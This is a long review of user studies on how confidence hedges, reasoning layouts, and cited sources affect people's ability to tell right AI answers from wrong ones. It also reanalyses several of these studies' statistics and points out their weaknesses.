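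The prompt for the unsure version asked the model to explain why it was not sure, so it had to find objections even to answers that were right. In one example about two carts that collide and stick together, the model wrote that it was not sure of the correct answer and then endorsed a wrong one. Readers may have responded to such objections as well as to the phrase "not sure". A third experiment, with 81 people, partly addresses this problem by having the models rewrite their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure. In the published example, the reasoning stayed almost the same. Matching the wording narrowed both gaps by similar amounts.

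Matched wording improved people's judgments about the model, but it did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, given after seeing the model's, more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if the reader has no better one. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

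### "I'm not sure, but..."

An earlier experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), did let people use any resource they liked, including the web. The researchers gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional "AI system A", which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of the answers were wrong.

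One of these groups saw answers without hedges. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, worded in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonally for the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct answers | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
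|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges reduced agreement and raised accuracy by about 9 points, and both changes were significant. In an exploratory analysis, the gain came from people accepting fewer wrong answers. Impersonal hedges shifted both measures in the same direction, but not significantly. This is weak evidence that first-person hedges work better, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. The one clear difference was that people shown first-person hedges were less willing to use the system.

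Random hedges most likely helped by prompting people to check other sources. In the group with first-person hedges, people reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. They were also about as accurate on the answers without a hedge (74%) as on those with one (76%), so seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with every answer.

That extra care improved accuracy because the AI was wrong half the time and the web usually had the right answer. People without the AI searched for 93% of the questions and had the highest accuracy. With the hedges, people did roughly as well as they would have without an assistant. If a model were right nine times out of ten, random hedges would mostly lead people to check answers that were already right.

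### Labels and percentages in a chatbot

A product can also display confidence outside the text of the answer. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) studied such displays, which it calls factuality indicators, through 8 interviews, a survey of 1,000 people and an experiment with 5,151. All the participants were in the United States and already used AI chatbots.

In the survey, 79% of people thought it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for games and entertainment. Yet asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among their least common ways of checking an answer. They more often looked for information online or reviewed the chatbot's sources.

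For the experiment, each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. It appeared with no indicator or with one of these five:

- a small label for high or low confidence
- the same message in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
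- icons for sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

People rated the answer and the chatbot, then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again.

Before participants learned this, the indicators had small effects. Labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages, but ratings often did not differ from those of people who saw no indicator. The level of confidence shown had a more consistent effect. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. The same participants rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. The confidence level therefore affected ratings as much as correctness did, even though the experimenters had set it without regard to correctness.

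Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a reliable effect on trust or overall impressions. Trust then depended mainly on correctness, rising by about half a point after a right answer and falling by 1.4 points after a wrong one. The choice of indicator can still matter to designers, because an indicator is meant to help users decide whether to believe an answer, and outside an experiment they may never learn whether it was right.

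Warren and colleagues' experiment gives a better reason to make confidence indicators accurate than to make them all cautious. They suggest that designers should prefer cautious indicators, because a confident error reduces trust more than a hesitant right answer does. Trust did fall further on average when the confidence had been high (by 0.57 points, compared with 0.41), but high confidence had also made people's first impressions more favourable, so their trust had further to fall. The experiment measured only ratings of a single screenshot, so it can't show whether anyone would have followed the advice.

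### Words, numbers and colour

Confidence stated in words is easy to read and fits naturally into an answer, but its effects are hard to predict. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after seeing different introductory phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "certain" is too large for that. A designer can safely use two or three phrases that express clearly different levels of confidence, but shouldn't expect readers to notice small differences in wording.

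Numbers can express finer differences, and most of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred them, but the interviewees disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Someone who reads "85% confident" as "already checked" has no reason to check the answer. A sentence such as "about 85 in 100 answers with this score are right" would remove much of the ambiguity.

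Colour can mark the doubtful phrase within an answer, whereas a label or percentage usually applies to the whole answer. The evidence on colour is thin and mixed. Warren and colleagues describe one study in which highlighting text according to how factual it was made answers easier to check and increased trust. In another, highlighting the uncertain parts reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. Kim and colleagues mention a music recommender that expressed confidence through both wording and colour coding. Accurate signals increased trust the most without encouraging overreliance, but the wording may have caused this effect. Colours also need a key, because one reader could take amber to mean "probably wrong" and another could take it to mean "not yet checked".

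None of these experiments compares how well words, numbers and colour help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Warren and colleagues came closest by comparing labels with percentages, but they measured trust and other impressions.

### Why the confidence has to track accuracy

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right and marks 50 answers "sure" and 50 "not sure". A user accepts every answer marked "sure" and rejects the rest.

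| Model's confidence | Right among "sure" | Right among "not sure" | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks accuracy | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 45 of 70 (64%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| Doesn't track accuracy | 35 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 35 of 70 (50%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The user behaves the same way in both rows, but the label helps only in the first. Replacing "sure" with "90%" or green text would change neither row. Half of the "not sure" answers in the first row are right, so that label should prompt a check rather than a rejection. Someone who carefully checked only those 50 answers could catch 25 of the 30 errors.

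A signal also fails if it hardly varies, as with the probabilities in Cohen and colleagues' law-school experiment. Prompting a model for its confidence may not give a good signal either. Steyvers and colleagues cite evidence that confidence expressed in words is less accurate than confidence read from the model's probabilities, and Kim and colleagues cite work showing that the hedges models produce unprompted match their accuracy poorly. The best cut-offs also varied between models, with "sure" fitting GPT-3.5 above 75% but GPT-4o above 60%. A designer therefore has to test the chosen model on questions like those its users ask, measure how often its answers are right at each level of confidence, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

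Even a well-calibrated probability of this kind applies only to the answer. Steyvers and colleagues calculated each probability without using the explanation that readers saw, so a model can assign a justifiably high probability to a correct answer and still include a faulty step in its explanation.

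## Choosing the layout of the reasoning

The layout of the reasoning may help a reader find a faulty step that a confidence score can't reveal, because layout determines which statements appear next to each other and which the reader has to find within a sentence.

### One error in four layouts

A floor is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, and each tile is a six-inch square. The floor therefore measures 60 by 120 inches, or 5 by 10 feet, and its area is 50 square feet. If a model makes a single mistake, converting 120 inches to 12 feet, it gets 60 square feet, and a customer who trusts that answer buys a fifth more flooring than they need.

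As a paragraph, the reasoning might read:

> The floor is 10 tiles wide, which makes 60 inches or 5 feet, and 20 tiles long, which makes 120 inches or 12 feet, so its area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

The wrong conversion is in the middle of the sentence, which ends with a correct multiplication. A reader who checks only that multiplication will find nothing wrong.

The same reasoning as numbered steps:

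1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches.
2. 60 inches is 5 feet.
3. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches.
4. 120 inches is 12 feet.
5. The area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet.

The incorrect conversion now has its own line, step 4, so a reader can point to it. But the correct conversion is two lines above, and nothing prompts the reader to compare them.

Pseudo-code imitates a computer program without following the strict rules of a programming language:

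```
width_in  = 10 * 6                 gives 60
length_in = 20 * 6                 gives 120
width_ft  = width_in / 12          gives 5
length_ft = length_in / 10         gives 12
area      = width_ft * length_ft   gives 60
```

The two conversions are adjacent and should match, so the 10 stands out. But the paragraph never mentioned dividing by 10. Whoever turns it into code has to supply an operation, and could just as easily write 120 / 12 = 12, which looks fine to anyone who doesn't redo the division. If software runs that line instead of just displaying it, the result is 10 and the error disappears.

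A graph of the reasoning has two branches. One runs from "10 tiles" through "60 inches" to "5 feet", the other runs from "20 tiles" through "120 inches" to "12 feet", and both lead to "60 square feet". Readers can quickly spot a problem by comparing the branches, because the floor has twice as many tiles one way as the other, but 12 is not twice 5. They can also see that the faulty conversion affects the area but not the width. However, the arrow from 120 inches to 12 feet looks the same as every other arrow, and unless it has a label, the graph doesn't show how inches were converted to feet.

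A designer can add colour to any of these layouts, for example by showing every width in blue and every length in orange. This makes the length easier to follow from line to line, but the wrong figure is the same orange as the correct ones. No layout shows that the model has misread the question. If the tiles were really 12 inches wide, every layout would be wrong from the first step, and readers could notice only by looking back at the question.

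### Four interfaces for the same steps

In a paper for the 2026 Intelligent User Interfaces conference, Zhou and colleagues compared layouts like these by having 125 undergraduates at two American universities check solutions to grade-school word problems. All the students had taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school, so most could presumably have solved the problems themselves.

The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the reasoning with tags marking its parts. A second model then turned the tagged text into one of four web pages. One page showed ordinary text. The other three showed the reasoning as steps, as code or as a graph, and all three also had several aids:

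- the question beside the reasoning
- a summary of the important quantities
- a colour for each variable
- buttons for playing the steps one at a time

Each student used one interface for ten explanations. They judged whether each explanation was correct and, if not, named the step that was wrong.

| Interface | Correct judgments | Faulty step named | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
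| Interactive steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students who used any of the interactive interfaces did significantly better than those who read plain text at judging explanations and at finding the faulty step. The three interactive interfaces did not differ significantly in the accuracy of students' judgments. Students who used the graph were about seven seconds faster than those who read plain text, but no two interfaces differed significantly in time.

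Nine of the ten explanations each student saw were wrong, so a student who answered "wrong" every time would have scored 90%, higher than the average with any interface. With so few correct explanations, an interface that only made students more suspicious would look like an improvement.

Students rejected more wrong explanations with the graph than with plain text. To reach 73.5% overall, students with plain text must have rejected between 70.6% of the wrong explanations, if they all accepted the one correct explanation, and 81.7%, if none did. The same calculation for the graph gives a range of 84.0% to 95.1%. But it can't determine how many students also rejected the correct explanation. With about 31 students per interface and one correct explanation each, the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference in how often students rejected it.

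Error localization is better evidence because someone who calls every explanation wrong still has to find the faulty step. It is unclear from the paper whether these percentages cover all the wrong explanations or only the ones students flagged. Either way, suspicion alone does not easily explain a 19-point difference between plain text and the graph.

In a revised version of the paper, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They explain that they wanted each student to see all nine types of planted error, and that adding nine correct explanations would have made the test too tiring. They could have avoided the imbalance by giving each student five correct and five wrong explanations and rotating the types of error between students. The revision also reports results for each error type. None showed a significant difference between interfaces, which is unsurprising because each student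 saw only one example of each type.

The paper reports the same test result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for accuracy, localization and time. This is probably a copying error, like the repeated statistic in Cohen and colleagues' paper, and it affects at least two of the three results. The value most likely belongs to accuracy. The gap between plain text and the graph is wider for localization than for accuracy in the pairwise comparisons, so the overall statistic for localization should have been larger. For time, a p-value of 0.004 would be surprising because no pair differed significantly. The pairwise comparisons have different values for each measure and support the main finding without the overall test. The revision's limitations section discusses only the mix of right and wrong explanations, not the repeated statistic.

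The graph differed from plain text in layout, but it also added a summary, colours, buttons and the question alongside. The interactive steps had these aids but kept the reasoning as text, which helps separate the effect of the aids from that of the layout. Compared with plain text, the interactive steps improved accuracy by 7.1 points and localization by 13.2, while the graph improved them by 12.1 and 19.1. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require a graph, and the graph's remaining 5-point advantage in accuracy could be due to chance.

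We can't tell from the experiment which aid mattered. When students rated each aid, 85% of those who used the graph gave the colours a neutral or positive rating, compared with 81% for code and 74% for steps. Because these figures include neutral ratings, they overstate how many students liked the colours. Ratings differed most clearly for showing one step at a time, which 97% of students with the graph rated neutral or positive, but only 57% with the code. A program already has one operation per line, so revealing the lines slowly may just have annoyed students.

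The graph got the highest ratings from its users for satisfaction and for help in finding errors. The code got the highest ratings for engagement, and the steps got the highest ratings as a way to study mathematics in future. Each student saw only one interface, so the ratings don't show which one students would choose.

### Six ways of generating the reasoning

Zhou and colleagues rearranged reasoning that a model had already written. A designer can also prompt the model to organise its reasoning differently from the start. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested six such formats, using reasoning written by GPT-5.

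For the tile problem, a step-by-step prompt would produce something like the numbered list above. A plan-then-solve prompt would produce a plan, such as "find each side in feet, then multiply", followed by the solution. A subquestion prompt would produce a series of questions, such as how wide the floor is and how long it is, each answered before the next. A template prompt would lead the model to retrieve a general recipe for area problems and fill in the numbers. The remaining formats were a direct answer and a set of separate step-by-step solutions with the final answer chosen by majority vote.

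The researchers recruited 50 people in university classes. Each person worked on arithmetic, logic or factual questions, and checked one question for errors. They saw that question in all six formats, in random order. Some explanations had one planted error, and the others had none. At the end, participants chose the format they found most helpful overall, though five saw no difference.

| Format | Chose it as most helpful | Noticed a planted error | Named the right step | False alarms |
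|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Step by step | 11 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Several solutions and a vote | 0 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Plan, then solve | 13 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Subquestions | 11 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Template | 7 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

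The percentages for naming the right step leave out people who missed the error or answered "I cannot determine". Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and subquestions but check reasoning better when it is step by step.

The counts are some evidence of a difference in localization. A 95% interval for the share who named the right step runs from about 78% to 99% for step-by-step reasoning and from 37% to 76% for plan-then-solve. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.004. Counting people who named no step as failures changes the shares to 21 of 24 and 12 of 24 and raises p to about 0.01. These tests treat the judgments as independent, although the same people saw every format. Six formats also make 15 possible pairs, so the chance of finding at least one gap this large is higher than the p-value for a single pair.

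The false-alarm rates are much weaker evidence. The difference between 7.7% and 19.2% is three people, and the same test gives p = 0.42. An answer of "I cannot determine" about a correct explanation also counts as a false alarm, so some of the five people in the 19.2% may only have been unsure.

The formats did not clearly differ in how often people noticed that something was wrong. People noticed 92% to 96% of the planted errors in every format, and the rate was lowest for step-by-step reasoning, though by less than one person. The share of correct explanations that people accepted was higher than the share of wrong ones they accepted by 84 points for step-by-step reasoning and 77 points for plan-then-solve. This 7-point difference is smaller than its standard error of about 12 points. The evidence is therefore about how well people find the faulty step once they suspect an error, and it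 gives little indication of whether they would reject a wrong answer.

### Whether the plan caused the difficulty

Step-by-step and plan-then-solve explanations each had only six planted errors, three in arithmetic and three in logic, so about four people judged each error. One or two badly placed errors could produce much of the 38-point gap in localization.

Participants who identified the step containing the error then chose the type of error from a list. With step-by-step reasoning, 10 of 21 chose the type that the researchers had assigned, compared with none of 12 with plan-then-solve. This gives some reason to suspect that the plan-then-solve errors were more ambiguous, though the format may also have made them harder to classify.

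A plan can make it unclear which step is faulty. Suppose the plan for the tile problem includes "divide inches by 10 to get feet", and a later step does that. The mistake begins in the plan, but a reader could reasonably name the later step, where the wrong number first appears. If a product asks users to report a faulty step, it should probably accept either one.

Seeing the same question six times must also have helped participants notice errors. After a few versions, they probably knew the right answer, and a version that disagreed with the others would stand out. Random ordering spreads this advantage evenly across the formats, but the repetition may explain why nearly everyone noticed the errors. Users who see a single explanation won't have this advantage.

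The finding that people prefer worse formats is also fragile, because plan-then-solve was the most popular choice by just two votes. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 people chose step by step, 9 chose subquestions and 6 chose plan-then-solve, so participants had some idea of what helped them. But they preferred subquestions to step by step for locating errors, by 13 to 10, although they located errors about equally well with both.

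Lim and colleagues also warn that people trust the preferred formats highly but are not very willing to verify them. On five-point scales, people rated their willingness to rely on the reasoning at 4.04 for step by step and 3.88 for plan-then-solve. Their average verification ratings, from 1 ("would definitely verify") to 5 ("would not verify"), were 2.44 and 2.64 respectively. People trusted step-by-step reasoning more and were almost as likely to say they would check it, so the warning applies to it about as well. Only the direct answer clearly differed, at 1.84, which suggests people feel a stronger need to check when they see little reasoning.

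### How the format can change the answer

Lim and colleagues kept only questions that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats, which left 27 of 140 candidates. This made the formats comparable, but it also removed the effect that prompting a model to reason in a particular format can have on its accuracy, which matters in a product.

*What if you said that differently?*, an earlier paper by Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2024), shows how large that effect can be. Its system wrote an explanation of a passage, then answered a question from the explanation alone, so a mistake or omission in the explanation could carry through to the answer.

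In one passage, a goddess revives a young man called Eshmun, and the question is what her name is. An annotated report quotes the relevant phrases and adds an inference to each, for example that "the grieving goddess" is Astarte. A procedure applies fixed operations, such as "extract the relevant sentences" and "identify the goddess". Subquestions and a decision tree both split the question into smaller ones, but the tree allows only yes-or-no answers. The last format only extracts sentences and fills in who the pronouns refer to.

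Malaviya and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and tested each format on general passages and on medical abstracts. The table shows how often the system's first answer was right, and what share of a sample of wrong answers it corrected after a person gave feedback on the explanation.

| Format | Right at first: general | Right at first: medical | Right after feedback: general | Right after feedback: medical |
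|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted sentences | 57% | 62% | 30% | 15% |
| Annotated report | 60% | 70% | 38% | 20% |
| Procedure | 66% | 68% | 39% | 9% |
| Subquestions | 54% | 69% | 37% | 14% |
| Decision tree | 69% | 47% | 38% | 17% |

The decision tree was the best of these formats on general passages and by far the worst on medical ones. Without any explanation, the model got about 70% right on both. A current model would probably do better in every format, but the result is a good reason to measure accuracy again after any prompt change that alters the format of the model's reasoning.

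The feedback results measure how easily people can repair an explanation. Participants knew the model's answer was wrong and were steering it towards the right one, so they didn't have to detect the error. On general passages, the four formats with some visible reasoning did about equally well. On medical abstracts, the annotated report did best and the fixed procedure worst. One participant objected that a study of vitamin D had no control group. That objection is easy to add to free text but doesn't fit any of the procedure's operations.

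Participants found it easiest to give feedback on extracted sentences, but this feedback was no more effective than feedback on other formats. A team that collects corrections from users should therefore count how many corrections work, not just ask users whether giving them was easy.

A separate group of 84 people rated how well each format helped them understand the reasoning and how likely they were to trust the answer. They rated the annotated report well on both kinds of text, and valued quotations and depth of reasoning most. But every answer in this part was correct, so the ratings can't show whether people would have trusted the annotated report when it was wrong.

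### How far the two 2026 experiments conflict

Zhou's and Lim's experiments changed different things, so their results may not conflict, even though Zhou's appears to favour more structure and Lim's less. Zhou and colleagues displayed the same steps in different ways, while Lim and colleagues compared different pieces of reasoning, which could vary in length, wording and detail as well as organisation. The formats also differed, with a graph, code and playback buttons only in Zhou's experiment and plan-then-solve reasoning only in Lim's.

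Ordinary step-by-step reasoning is the only format in both experiments. Readers named the faulty step 66.1% of the time in Zhou's experiment and 95.5% in Lim's. This 29-point difference is larger than the one between Zhou's best and worst interfaces. It may come from the errors, the chance to compare six versions, or the way Lim's web page divided every explanation into selectable steps. Neither figure is a dependable estimate of how well people check step-by-step reasoning in general.

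The two sets of results can both be right. Zhou's graph and code mostly rearranged statements that readers had to check anyway. A plan or template adds statements, so readers also have to check the plan and whether the later steps follow it. Structure might help when it makes existing steps easier to compare and hinder when it gives people more to read. Subquestions don't fit this account neatly, because they also add text, yet people located errors in them almost as well as in plain steps.

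A direct test would separate the effects that these experiments mix together. It would use step-by-step solutions, half of them correct and half with one planted error. The experimenter would convert each solution into a paragraph, numbered steps, a plan with its execution, code and a graph, and show each version with and without the interactive aids. Each participant would see a given problem only once.

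For now, numbered steps beside the question are a sensible default for short calculations. They did well in Lim's experiment, and most of the improvement in Zhou's came from adding aids to them. They are also easy to produce, work on a small screen and don't need a second model to draw anything. A graph or code display is worth the extra complexity only if it does better in a test with the product's own users.

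### A graph and a text with the same content

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a graph. In the study, GPT-5.4 turned its reasoning into an argument map, which links a conclusion to the statements that support or oppose it. Software then produced a text version and a graph version from that map, so both had the same underlying content.

The experiment had 204 participants and used verbal and visual reasoning problems. On verbal problems, the graph helped people calibrate their trust better. The benefit was larger on harder questions and for people who scored higher on analytical thinking. On visual problems, the graph made calibration worse.

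People found the graph more demanding and less satisfying on verbal problems, where it improved their performance, and more engaging and helpful on visual problems, where it hurt their performance. This is stronger evidence of a mismatch between preference and performance than Lim's two votes, and it resembles the reversal that Buçinca and colleagues found with pictures of food. A designer who chose the version users liked would have picked the worse one for both kinds of problem.

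Argument maps helped with verbal arguments but hindered with visual puzzles, and the reason may be that the two tasks are difficult in different ways. In a verbal argument, the reader has to work out which statement supports which, and the map draws those links. In a visual puzzle, as Cohen and colleagues suggested, the difficulty is matching statements to shapes. A diagram of the statements doesn't make that easier and adds a second image. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly.

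Even here, layout wasn't the only difference. The graph showed shortened statements, with the full text available when the reader pointed at a box, and readers could open and close its branches. Some of the benefit could therefore come from the shorter text or from having to explore the graph. This matters mainly to a designer who plans to put a static diagram in a report rather than use all of these features together.

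The ten people who tried an early version explained what makes a graph hard to use. Reading boxes with full sentences felt like rereading the text. Unlabelled lines made the relationships unclear, and large graphs required a lot of dragging. One participant suggested a limit of three or four layers with three to five boxes in each. The tile problem fits easily within that limit, but a graph of it isn't much better than five numbered lines.

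### Traces too long to read

The explanations in Lim's experiment averaged fewer than four steps. A reasoning model's trace can have more than a hundred, including abandoned attempts and corrections, and is slow to read even when the steps are numbered. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users who had looked for errors in a trace. Several complained about length and repetition. Four couldn't connect conclusions to their premises because the model kept revising earlier statements.

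Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, which combines diagrams with automatic error detection. It splits a reasoning trace into sentences, identifies those that make a checkable claim, and works out which earlier sentences each claim depends on. It then searches the web for evidence about factual claims and uses a logic solver to test whether conclusions follow from their premises. One diagram gives an overview of the trace and shows how errors spread through it, and another shows the premises behind each step.

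Separating facts from logic is useful because either can be wrong when the other is right. In one example, a model must calculate how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It subtracts correctly but uses 1992 as the launch year instead of 1990. A reader who sees only that the final step is wrong might look for an arithmetic mistake. Similarly, in the tile problem, the display should mark "12 feet" as the error and "60 square feet" as a result that depends on it.

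Software that flags errors can also mislead. ReasonDiag marks a factual claim as an error when its sources conflict or when it finds none, so that it misses as few errors as possible. Some correct claims will carry a warning, so users have to check the evidence before they reject a step. The diagram can also lack links. Chen and colleagues chose their method for finding premises partly because earlier work reported that it recovers 90% of them, which would leave out one link in ten. A reader who follows the arrows back from a wrong conclusion could then miss the statement that caused it.

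After interviewing sixteen people who tried ReasonDiag, the researchers concluded that it helps users find errors and their causes better than plain text does. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out whether people can use such a complicated display, but they don't measure how many errors users catch or how many correct steps they reject. If users do better with ReasonDiag, they may simply be following its warning flags, in which case a plain list of steps with the same flags might work just as well.

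## Adding sources and highlighted evidence

If a model starts from the wrong population figure for a country, a reader can check every step of its reasoning, in any layout, and find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the reader needs information from outside the model's text, such as a web page or a report.

### What a reader has to do to check

Suppose someone asks whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, and a model wrongly answers yes. Brazil has about 213 million people and the continent about 430 million, so the true share is about half. The reader can see this evidence in several forms.

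| Form of evidence | What the reader sees | What checking takes |
|---|---|---|
| Link | The address of a page about Brazil | Open the page, find both populations (perhaps on different pages) and compare them |
| Numbered citation | A small number after a sentence | Work out which claim the number covers, then do everything a link requires |
| Quoted passage | Two sentences that give the populations | Compare the figures, and confirm that the quotation is genuine |
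| Highlight in the source text | The whole passage with both figures marked | Compare the figures, and read around the marks for anything important |

The last two forms take less effort, but they rely more on software, which can pick the wrong sentence. If it quotes only Brazil's population, the reader still can't tell whether the answer is right.

A model can also mention a source without giving the reader anything to inspect. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) gives the example "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday" and calls such wording a verification signifier. A user who doubts the date can ask the model to confirm it, but the confirmation comes from the same system that made the claim.

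### ChatGPT users who checked sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. Each person had a general question, a health or legal question and a maths question. They could send ChatGPT as many messages as they liked and open any sources it gave, but they could not search the web themselves.

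ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of 48 cases, and participants agreed with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they agreed with it in 9 of those. On average, they were slightly more confident when they agreed with a wrong answer (6.15 out of 7) than when they agreed with a right one (5.97).

Participants then retried the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong. They gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

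Sources seemed to help more. Across both rounds, participants reached the right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and they had checked sources in 7 of them. One question was how many grains of rice go on the last square of a Go board if the number doubles on every square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant accepted its answer at first, then found the mistake by checking a source.

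These numbers are small, and thinking aloud probably made people more careful than usual. They opened sources in 64% of the cases where ChatGPT provided some, compared with 26% in the larger experiment that followed.

### Explanations and sources in a controlled experiment

For that preregistered experiment, Kim and colleagues turned surprising facts from children's books into questions with two possible answers. They kept 12 that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. Each of the 308 participants saw eight of these questions, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. The eight answers covered every combination of right or wrong, with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. The researchers prompted ChatGPT to write the explanations, including those that defended wrong answers. The links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and all led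 to real and relevant pages.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points | 51.5% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the questions chosen were ones whose wrong answers most people already found plausible. So the changes in agreement rates from row to row are more informative than the rates themselves.

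Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with its right answers and less with its wrong ones (p = 0.002 for the difference between the two effects). Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just changing how often they agreed overall. The improvement was modest, and even with sources, people did barely better than chance.

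Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.5 percentage points and with wrong ones by 8.7. If the model were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would be correct 74% of the time with sources and an explanation, and 69% with sources alone. People would be more accurate with sources alone only if the model were right less than about 57% of the time. At 90%, leaving out the explanation makes sense only if accepting a wrong answer does at least about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

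When Theta gave an explanation without sources, people rated how well it justified its answer almost the same whether the answer was right (5.52 on a seven-point scale) or wrong (5.51). When the response also had sources, the ratings were 5.99 for right answers and 5.44 for wrong ones. An explanation also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%.

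### Whether people open the links

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and only 45 opened one every time they could. The next table separates the responses by what people did.

| Sources | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opened at least one | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| Had links but opened none | 74.8% | 75.8% |
| Had no links | 72.7% | 80.5% |

Participants who opened a link agreed with correct answers 19 percentage points more often than with incorrect ones. Those who didn't open any couldn't tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Participants chose whether to open links, so the difference may partly reflect that more careful people were more likely to do so. Those who opened links also took about twice as long per question (2.1 minutes versus 1.1).

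Even after opening a source, people accepted 63% of Theta's wrong answers. The experiment doesn't show why. Perhaps they couldn't find the relevant sentence, or they stopped checking once the page looked respectable. In either case, quoting the sentence beside the answer might help more than adding another link.

### Contradictions within an explanation

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Another included the claim that skin contains more water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third described the platypus as the only mammal that doesn't bear live young, then mentioned echidnas.

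People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent (p = 0.002). This is probably because a contradiction puts a claim and the evidence against it in the same paragraph, so readers can spot the problem by comparing sentences, without a link or outside knowledge. Nineteen participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself.

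Kim and colleagues also report that people relied less on contradictory explanations than on wrong answers without any explanation, but the difference is only about 3.5 points, which is smaller than its standard error. The contradictions seem to have cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation without making people warier than they would be of an answer alone.

The contradictions arose by chance in three questions, and the wrong answers to those questions may have been easier to spot anyway. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. That could help, but the explanations for nine of the 12 wrong answers contained no contradictions.

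### Citations that people don't read

A reader can also treat a citation as a mark of quality without ever looking at it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got search results related to the answer as citations, while others got links left over from earlier participants' questions. Each citation was shown as a number, and its web address appeared only when someone pointed the mouse at it.

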